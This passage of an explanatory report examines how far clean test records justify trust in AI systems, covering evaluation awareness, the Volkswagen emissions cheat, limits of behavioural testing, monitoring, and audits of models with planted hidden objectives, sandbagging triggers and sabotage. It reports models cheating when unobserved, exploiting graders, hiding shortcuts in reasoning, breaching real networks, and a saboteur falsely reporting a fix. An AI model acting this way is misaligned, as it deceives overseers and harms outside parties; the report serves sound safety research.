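| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation justified, as a multiple of the clean record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

The last figure is so large because somebody who begins 95% sure that there is no fault hardly needs the record. The record contributes most when the next step is short. An assessor who begins only 50% sure can still be 95% confident in a next step one-fifth as long as the record.

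Utah's prescription trial moves from 250 patients to another 1,000, four times as many. Under this model, a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the second phase will cause no serious harm must be about 91% sure before the first phase that the AI has no dangerous fault. California moves from 50,000 supervised miles to 50,000 without a driver, which would require about 82%. Both figures are too low in practice, because humans supervised the first stage.

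The method also limits how fast a fleet should grow. If the number of mining trucks stays the same, two clean months justify ten more. If the company adds trucks at a steady rate, the same amount of driving takes less time, and one clean year justifies only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1) instead of five. Bishop and colleagues simulated a company that runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Its confidence horizon falls to 10 months when the expansion begins. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. Utah and California require a minimum record before each stage, but they probably should also use that record to decide how large the next stage may be, which they don't do now.

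The theory's assumptions hold best for simple machines in controlled places. A small braking system in a mine might have no dangerous fault, but nobody could plausibly say this of a network that drives through a city. The assessor can instead start from a belief that the failure rate is below some small level, but then the forecast can never be better than that level unless she adds other evidence. If she chooses 1 in 1,000, the forecast will still be 1 in 1,000 after a billion clean trials.

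As with the rule of three, the system and its surroundings must not get worse. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that there was a fault. Rejecting the argument after one mishap is reasonable in the first weeks of a trial but not for a large fleet, because a car that exactly meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million.

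Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, argued in his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* that building confidence from mishap-free road tests exposes the public to undue risk, even when the developer has reason to think the system is "probably perfect". He objects to releasing updates in phases for the same reason. He proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case instead of the miles driven.

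The objection is strong where other road users bear the risk without having agreed to it. But Bishop and colleagues also require good evidence before the first drive, and their formula shows how much the decision depends on that evidence. The two approaches seem compatible if the safety case has to justify the starting belief and the driving record can only add to it.

### Reusing a record after conditions change

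Discarding a system's old record after every change would waste good evidence, but counting it in full could be dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes counting it in part. Its example is a driverless car with a clean record from winter that now has to drive in the same city in summer.

For both seasons, the assessor starts with the same beliefs as in the braking example, 80% confidence in at most 1 failure in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The method then calculates the most pessimistic result that fits all these beliefs. With 200 clean summer trials, her confidence that the car fails on no more than 1 summer trial in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises it to 89.9%,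 about as much as adding 120 clean summer trials would.

More winter driving soon stops helping, because the remaining doubt is whether winter is a fair guide to summer. The theorem assumes the 90% figure is right, and counting difficult situations can't guarantee that, because a car that copes well with rain might still be confused by low sun. The theorem also doesn't cover changes in software, only changes in surroundings, and the researchers leave software for future work. Software changes are the harder case for AI, as the school bus violations by Waymo's cars suggest.

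### Records that leave out too much

The formulas also require data on the type of each failure. A braking monitor can fail by stopping the car unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish these. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented example with 50,000 decisions and four failures, two of each kind. An assessor with the coarse log would see only that there were four failures. The paper shows that data this coarse can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

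When the monitor brakes, even a better log can't show whether there would have been a crash otherwise. Somebody has to simulate what would have happened, and Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that the simulation is correct. The method also treats each decision as independent, although a car makes many decisions in a row about the same pedestrian.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can produce misleading records in a similar way. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of how agents recover after a task goes wrong. Such tests often check whether repeated runs identify the same recovery action as best. For one model, repeated runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen action worked only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because every action had failed, so all the actions tied for best.

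### Certificates for agents that act over many steps

Developers also use clean records to argue that an agent can't do something dangerous, such as setting up its own servers. A complete success would be rare, so they often divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and see whether it gets to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "clean sheet" when every attempt fails.

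The value of that record depends on what happens to the agent's progress when it fails. Suppose the task has four milestones and the agent gets 100 attempts, each a try at one milestone with a 10% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is just under 1%. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is about 99%.

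Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what a developer can certify about an agent that failed all ten trials at each of a task's four milestones. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If failures erase all progress, the test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more precise computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10 attempts. A certificate would therefore have to state how many attempts it covers and whether the agent can save its work. An agent that keeps files between sessions could make ten attempts in minutes.

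The theorem assumes that the agent must pass the milestones in order and can't find another route. It also assumes that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. This must hold at every point, not just on average. If one hidden condition, such as a leaked password, makes every step succeed together, a two-step task is as likely to succeed as a single step. Multiplying the two probabilities would then badly understate the risk, just as it does for three flight programs with the same bug.

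The researchers call the assumption that test results carry over to use the "transport assumption", and they state that the test itself does not check it. Better tools or instructions after release could make this assumption false, and so could a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

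## Models that can tell a test from real use

A system that recognises a test can pass it and still be unsafe in use. From the 2009 model year, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars, including Audis and Porsches. They met the legal standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

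### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In a laboratory test, a car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice to Volkswagen, which lists some of the signs the software used to detect such a test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car on rollers can run for miles without anyone steering. Repeating the laboratory test any number of times would not have revealed what the cars did on the road.

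The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on routes typical of California's large cities. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

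Questions raised by these results led regulators to the software, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by CARB, California's air quality regulator. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. A week later it announced that it would add screening for this kind of software to its checks on manufacturers. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

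The road tests worked because the driving was real and the equipment measured the exhaust directly. The cars also polluted on ordinary trips, so a few journeys were enough. An AI system that misbehaved once in a million tasks would be much harder to catch this way. Volkswagen also had to write its software on purpose, whereas training could make a neural network's behaviour depend on signs of testing without anyone intending it.

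### A child hiring an adult

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) explains the worry with an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser and cannot see CVs or check references, so must choose on the basis of an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child now, regardless of the consequences. The rest are "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

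All of the candidates can pass the same interview. If the child asks for a business plan, a sycophant can offer one that sounds good to an eight-year-old, and a schemer can offer whatever plan will win the job. The child could also let several candidates run the company for a while and keep the one who does best, which is a form of staged trust. Cotra argues that this fails too, because a schemer will do good work until the job is secure.

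Training has a similar problem, since it rewards a model for performing well regardless of why it does. Cotra illustrates this with an invented category of objects called "thneebs". If every thneeb in the training pictures has the same shape and is also red, people will probably expect the network to learn the shape. Networks tend to learn the colour instead, and people could not tell from perfect training scores which one a network had learned.

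The examiner is in a better position than the analogy suggests, because regulators can hire experts and measure results for themselves, as the engineers in West Virginia did. That should help against sycophants, whose poor results show up if somebody measures the right thing, but it helps less against schemers, whose results really are good as long as that serves their purpose.

Cotra reports that optimists think models may never develop long-term goals of their own, in which case calling them saints or schemers treats them too much like people. Optimists also argue that a simply honest model may be the easiest kind to produce by training. They add that developers could reward models for reporting one another's misconduct, and may get plenty of practice on mild cases before the stakes are high. Pessimists expect little time between the first real schemers and models too powerful to control.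 Interviews and work trials cannot settle this disagreement, but experiments on whether models recognise tests, and how they behave when they do, can provide evidence on part of it.

### How often models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

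The models in that experiment were asked directly, so the results show that they could recognise many tests, but not that they think about being tested during ordinary work. To address this, Anthropic's newer measurements use internal readouts from a model during its safety tests. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

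These figures could easily mislead, because a model might respond to a suspected test by breaking fewer rules or merely by remarking that the scenario looks artificial, and both could count as a choice. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can work out how far to discount the test results.

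### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a more direct test on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's report, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the model still misbehaved less than two older models did without suppression. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to have made the model look somewhat safer than it was, though suppressing internal signals may also have side effects unrelated to recognising tests.

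The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

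peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The 34% is also not an estimate for real use, because the task was artificial with or without the extra sentence. But a developer who had run only the labelled version would have underestimated cheating on the unlabelled one almost fivefold.

The same post shows how a better score can create false confidence. On a wider set of tasks built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when an ordinary coding task happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. The blogger's impression is that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

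Other companies' models also respond to how closely they are checked. *Why do models task game* examined models that earn credit for a task without properly doing it, and found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it did this. A model can also undermine a test of ability by recognizing it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. A score earned that way is a poor measure of the skill the benchmark was meant to test, finding obscure facts on the web.

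A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In each case the exercise involved breaking into a simulated network, and the instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake is therefore dangerous too, and Anthropic's guidelines for Claude advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

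The experiments so far mostly test whether models take shortcuts or cooperate with misuse. They show that signs of testing can change what some models do, which makes a clean test record less reliable. They are weak evidence for Cotra's schemer, a model that behaves well for months to get an opportunity later.

### What a test record cannot prove

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem. It uses four definitions.

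- **An evaluation regime**, E, is a fixed test procedure. However large it is, it can only cover a finite set of exchanges with the system.
- **An alignment hypothesis**, θ, is a complete account of how the system would behave in every possible exchange, including those that nobody has tested.
- **A policy**, π(a | h, z), gives the probability that the system takes action a after the exchange so far, h, and a signal, z. The signal is anything the system can observe that differs between tests and real use.
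- **Evaluation awareness** means that the policy depends on such a signal. It doesn't require understanding, because a habit of responding to the way test questions are formatted would count.

Suppose two hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour in every exchange the test covers but different behaviour somewhere else. The theorem is that no result of that test can tell them apart. The probability of any test record depends on what the tester does and how the system responds. The tester follows the same procedure in both cases, and the responses have the same probabilities by assumption. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, so no way of scoring it can distinguish the two hypotheses.

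Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, a 10% chance that it behaves well only in tests, and a 10% chance that it fails 1% of its tests. After 1,000 clean tests, she can practically rule out the last possibility. Her confidence that the model behaves well everywhere rises from 80% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%, and stays there even after a million more clean tests of the same kind.

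Santos-Grueiro also simulates a simple agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. The safe route has visible guardrails in every test layout, but only half the time in real use. One version of the agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the risky version 0.008%. In simulated use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the risky version 48.4%.

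Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model with openly available weights, to give one harmless label when its instructions signalled a test and another when they signalled real use. On new questions with the same signals, it chose the right label every time. Like the 2024 experiment in which a model wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year, this shows that a language model can learn to behave differently in response to such signals, but not that it would learn to do so without anyone intending it.

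The switch was also fragile. When the researcher reworded the signals, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. The researcher calls the drop from 100% a "policy risk gap" of 0.84 and suggests that the model chose a different policy in about 84% of cases. That seems overstated, because the model gave no valid label in two-thirds of cases, and it never chose the label for real use when the reworded instructions signalled a test. Mostly, the model failed to follow the answer format. Testers may be able to expose a crude switch by changing a test's wording, though a more capable model could have a sturdier one.

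### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that two hypotheses match wherever the tester looks and concludes that the tester can't tell them apart. The proof holds even without evaluation awareness, as long as the hypotheses differ somewhere outside the test. Awareness matters because it gives a reason why good behaviour might stop exactly where the testing does.

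The same argument applies to people, as shown by Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, but most doctors who pass exams are not murderers. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a model is to resemble θ′, and it cannot show that any real model is deceptive. Santos-Grueiro accepts this, and says that behavioural tests can still be used to find faults and to estimate how well a system complies under the conditions tested.

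Estimating that likelihood takes other evidence. Behaving well everywhere is simpler than checking for a test and then choosing how to behave, so training might produce the simpler policy first. But this assumes that the simpler policy scores just as well in training. If human raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood, a model that lies when nobody can check will outscore one that never lies. The results for Fable 5.2 suggest that training can produce at least some dependence on signs of testing, so the possibility deserves more weight than a purely logical one.

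The theorem also covers only one test procedure at a time. A Volkswagen with software designed to cheat emissions tests and a diesel that met the limits could produce the same results in the laboratory, but they were easy to tell apart on the road. Similarly, two models that perform the same on today's tests may perform differently on next year's. Inspecting the models' internals might also distinguish them, and auditors have tried this on models with planted objectives.

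### How training can spoil written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more evidence. The reasoning may show that a model is cheating or that it suspects a test, so two models could give identical answers but differ in their written reasoning. This evidence is useful only if the reasoning remains a fair account of what the model is doing.

Google found a case in which a model's written reasoning became less revealing of its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated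 with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left undisclosed rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly fourfold. An overseer who searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have seen a large apparent improvement while the problem got worse.

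The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The result doesn't imply that the model wanted to hide anything, because training had rewarded reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts.

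Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes such a method in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The main stage of training rewards the model for its actions and ignores its reasoning. He concedes that an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples, still puts some pressure on the reasoning it writes. A certificate that relies on written reasoning should therefore record whether training ever rewarded or penalised that reasoning. This is process evidence, which an outsider could not get from the finished model's answers.

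### Making tests resemble real use

If a model can't tell a test from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro gives this a mathematical form:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between how often the model does something in tests and how often it does it in real use. I measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test or in real use. If they reveal nothing, I and V are both zero. If tests and real use are equally common and the model can always tell them apart, I is about 0.69.

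The square root makes this guarantee hard to get. To limit the difference to one percentage point, a tester would need I to be no more than 0.00005. Even the best possible guesser would then be right at most 50.5% of the time. A difference of one percentage point would still allow a model to cause no harm in tests but cause harm in one of every 100 tasks in use. The formula gives an upper limit on the difference. Many models that recognise tests will differ by much less, but a tester can't assume that a particular model does.

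Testers can make their tests more realistic by drawing cases from real use. A company with an AI system that pays invoices could slip a few fraudulent ones into the ordinary queue, in the same formats and from the same kinds of supplier as the rest. The system should find this much harder to recognise as a test than a scenario with an invented company and an obviously suspicious supplier. This is the nearest equivalent to putting measuring equipment on a car and driving it to Washington State.

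But testers can copy real cases only from work the system has already done. If it has never paid more than $500, the company has no record of a $50,000 payment by the system to base a test on. Some opportunities are also too dangerous to offer for real, such as control over the company's security systems. Testers have to imitate these, and the system might recognise the imitation. It would then get its first real opportunity of that kind only after testing had ended.

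### Watching the system after release

Monitoring examines real use directly and finds problems that earlier tests missed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The cases found so far had little real-world impact.

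Monitoring can also be slow. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, though a Claude model might share some blind spots with the models it was checking. After the incidents, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", the kind of revision that honest monitoring should sometimes lead to.

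The method works best on harm that comes in small, repeated amounts. Volkswagen's cars polluted for years, and even Shipman's murders formed a pattern only after dozens of deaths. If an opportunity to cause serious harm comes up once in every 10 million tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it won't come up in a million monitored tasks. The record would then be clean regardless of what the system would have done with the opportunity. If the harm is quick and irreversible, monitoring will reveal the problem only after the harm is done.

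### Limiting what a failure could cost

A company can also limit the loss from any failure to an amount it can afford. If software outside the AI system stops it from paying more than $500 on any invoice or $10,000 in a day, and a clerk reviews the payments every evening, the company can lose at most $10,000 before the clerk checks. It doesn't need to know whether the system has recognised a test. This seems the strongest of the three replies because it depends least on predicting the system's behaviour.

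Staged trust works best when people can undo the damage. A money-back guarantee can cover a mistaken payment, but not a leaked secret or a death. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

The limits also have to be real during testing, because a model can do harm before there is a record to judge it by. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.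 AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

Staged trust adds a difficulty because a system with a good record is given a looser limit. When the invoice system is first allowed to pay $50,000, it can cause a larger loss than it could before, and its record of $500 payments can't show whether it will. The company can keep the first loss small by raising the limit in small steps and checking closely after each one. But some permissions can't be granted in small steps, such as the ability to switch off the system's own monitoring. The company gets its first evidence of whether the system will do that only once the system is able to.

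## Audits of models with a hidden objective planted in them

When an audit finds nothing wrong with an AI model, either the model is fine or the audit missed something, and usually nobody can tell which. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how often the audit succeeds. They can also count false alarms by including some harmless models.

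No fixed set of tests can distinguish two models that behave identically on all of them. But auditors may have other options, such as reading a model's training data, inspecting its internals, or training it further to see what changes.

### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its hidden objective concerned reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. They then planted the objective in four steps:

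1. They trained the model on AI-written documents that described the 52 errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.
3. They checked whether it also exploited the other five, and it did. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores.
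4. The model readily admitted to this objective when asked, so they also trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour.

### How the teams found the objective

Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. The teams first explored freely. Anthropic then gave each team one of the odd behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

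Auditors found clues in the model's behaviour, such as adding chocolate to sushi recipes. When they wrote the opening of a secret note and let the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

The fastest team examined the model's internals, and one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into more readable units called features. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward model errors, which led the team to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, worked equally well.

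The teams used the model's behaviour and internals mainly to work out where to look, and confirmed the hidden objective from the training data. Once a team had the documents, it could read the errors listed in them or ask the model what it knew about reward models.

The comparison between teams is weak evidence, however. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. A real model's training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

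Inspecting the internals did achieve one thing that searching the training data could not, which was to connect the model's behavior to reward model errors. An auditor who searches the data for the text of a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe relate to reward model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

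### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can play this game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas human auditors can play it only once because they then know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model and examine its training data and internals solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

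Pooling helps because different agents try different ideas. Five independent attempts would include at least one right answer about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), but someone still has to recognise the right one. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the results may be too favourable.

Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

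Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the game without giving the auditor the training data. An auditor with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences, won 12% to 15% of the time. Without one, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

To build this tool, Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The tool can invent details, and in one case it described a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The result is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal an objective auditors would otherwise miss, but the auditor still failed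 at least 85% of the time.

### A larger set of planted behaviours

A tool that finds one planted objective may not find others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with openly available weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

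The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. In this tool, a helper model writes a variety of openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. The tool doesn't read the model's internals, but it needs more control over the input than an ordinary chat window provides.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals did worse than the best of the other tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. When one tool altered the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

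Some of the failures came from the agent rather than its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the raw-text tool without the helper, it never used the tool. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, including those that read the model's internals.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trained models to report the behaviours they had learned. An agent using this method succeeded 59% of the time on the same set of models, against 53% for the next best method in that comparison. The advantage may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

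All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so none of these percentages can show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK's AISI set a harder test by including harmless models designed to look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. A model that hid its hacking ability, for example, might be released with weaker safeguards than it needed. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and another team had to tell them apart.

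One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a smaller, weaker model unless a string of special symbols came before its instructions. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only if the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. Of the three harmless models, one overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded to look larger.

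The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. They flagged Oak, but partly for the wrong reason, since they were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where it wasn't, and only 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, where it was.

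They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed it. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but they no longer counted Oak as a sandbagger. They finished with two out of five correct, slightly worse than guessing. They hadn't had time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, which later analysis suggests would have exposed it.

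The probes were more informative than the transcripts, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model or read its internals. Independent auditors are therefore least likely to be able to use the methods that showed promise.

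### Saboteurs that did not hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier problem. They trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. One model had to repair a crashing program that monitored for signs of misaligned AI. It made the program return empty lists of warning signs, then reported that it had fixed the program.

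An AI agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review these. He identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones.

In its overall report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts that scored highest for bad or bizarre behaviour. An audit that reported only averages would have missed two of the three.

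These samples are very small. With 95% confidence, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### Finding a fault without being able to correct it

Even when researchers can find useful information inside a model, they may not be able to make the model use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. One doctor wrote half of the cases, and the rest came from real patient messages. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%.

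The researchers then trained a probe to recognise hazards from the model's activations. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, was 98.2%. Subtracting 45% from 98% gives the reported gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does.

This gap seems overstated because its two figures use different measures. On the probe's scale, the model's own answers would score about 65%, which makes the gap 33 points. The program that marked the model's answers also missed some correct warnings because of their wording. A refined version raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%.

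The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 83%. The activations probably contain information about hazards that the model doesn't use in its answers, but 53 points is a poor estimate of how much.

The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues tried four methods of changing activations while a model was answering:

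- **Changing medical concepts.** In a second model, built around labelled concepts, this corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts had a similar effect.
- **Amplifying features.** A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 changed none of the model's decisions.
- **Patching one layer.** Pushing the activations at one layer towards those from successful cases corrected 16 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 5 of 65 correct detections.
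- **Steering.** A stronger push at a neighbouring layer corrected 19 missed hazards and spoiled 4 correct detections. This was the best result, and it raised the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80 out of 144.

This was one task on two fairly small models, and the researchers had to train their own sparse autoencoder on only 400 cases. Marks and colleagues did change their model's behaviour by switching features on and off, so correcting a model through its internals is sometimes possible. In the AISI exercise, training on one correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some harmless ones, so auditors could remove the fault without being sure which models had it.

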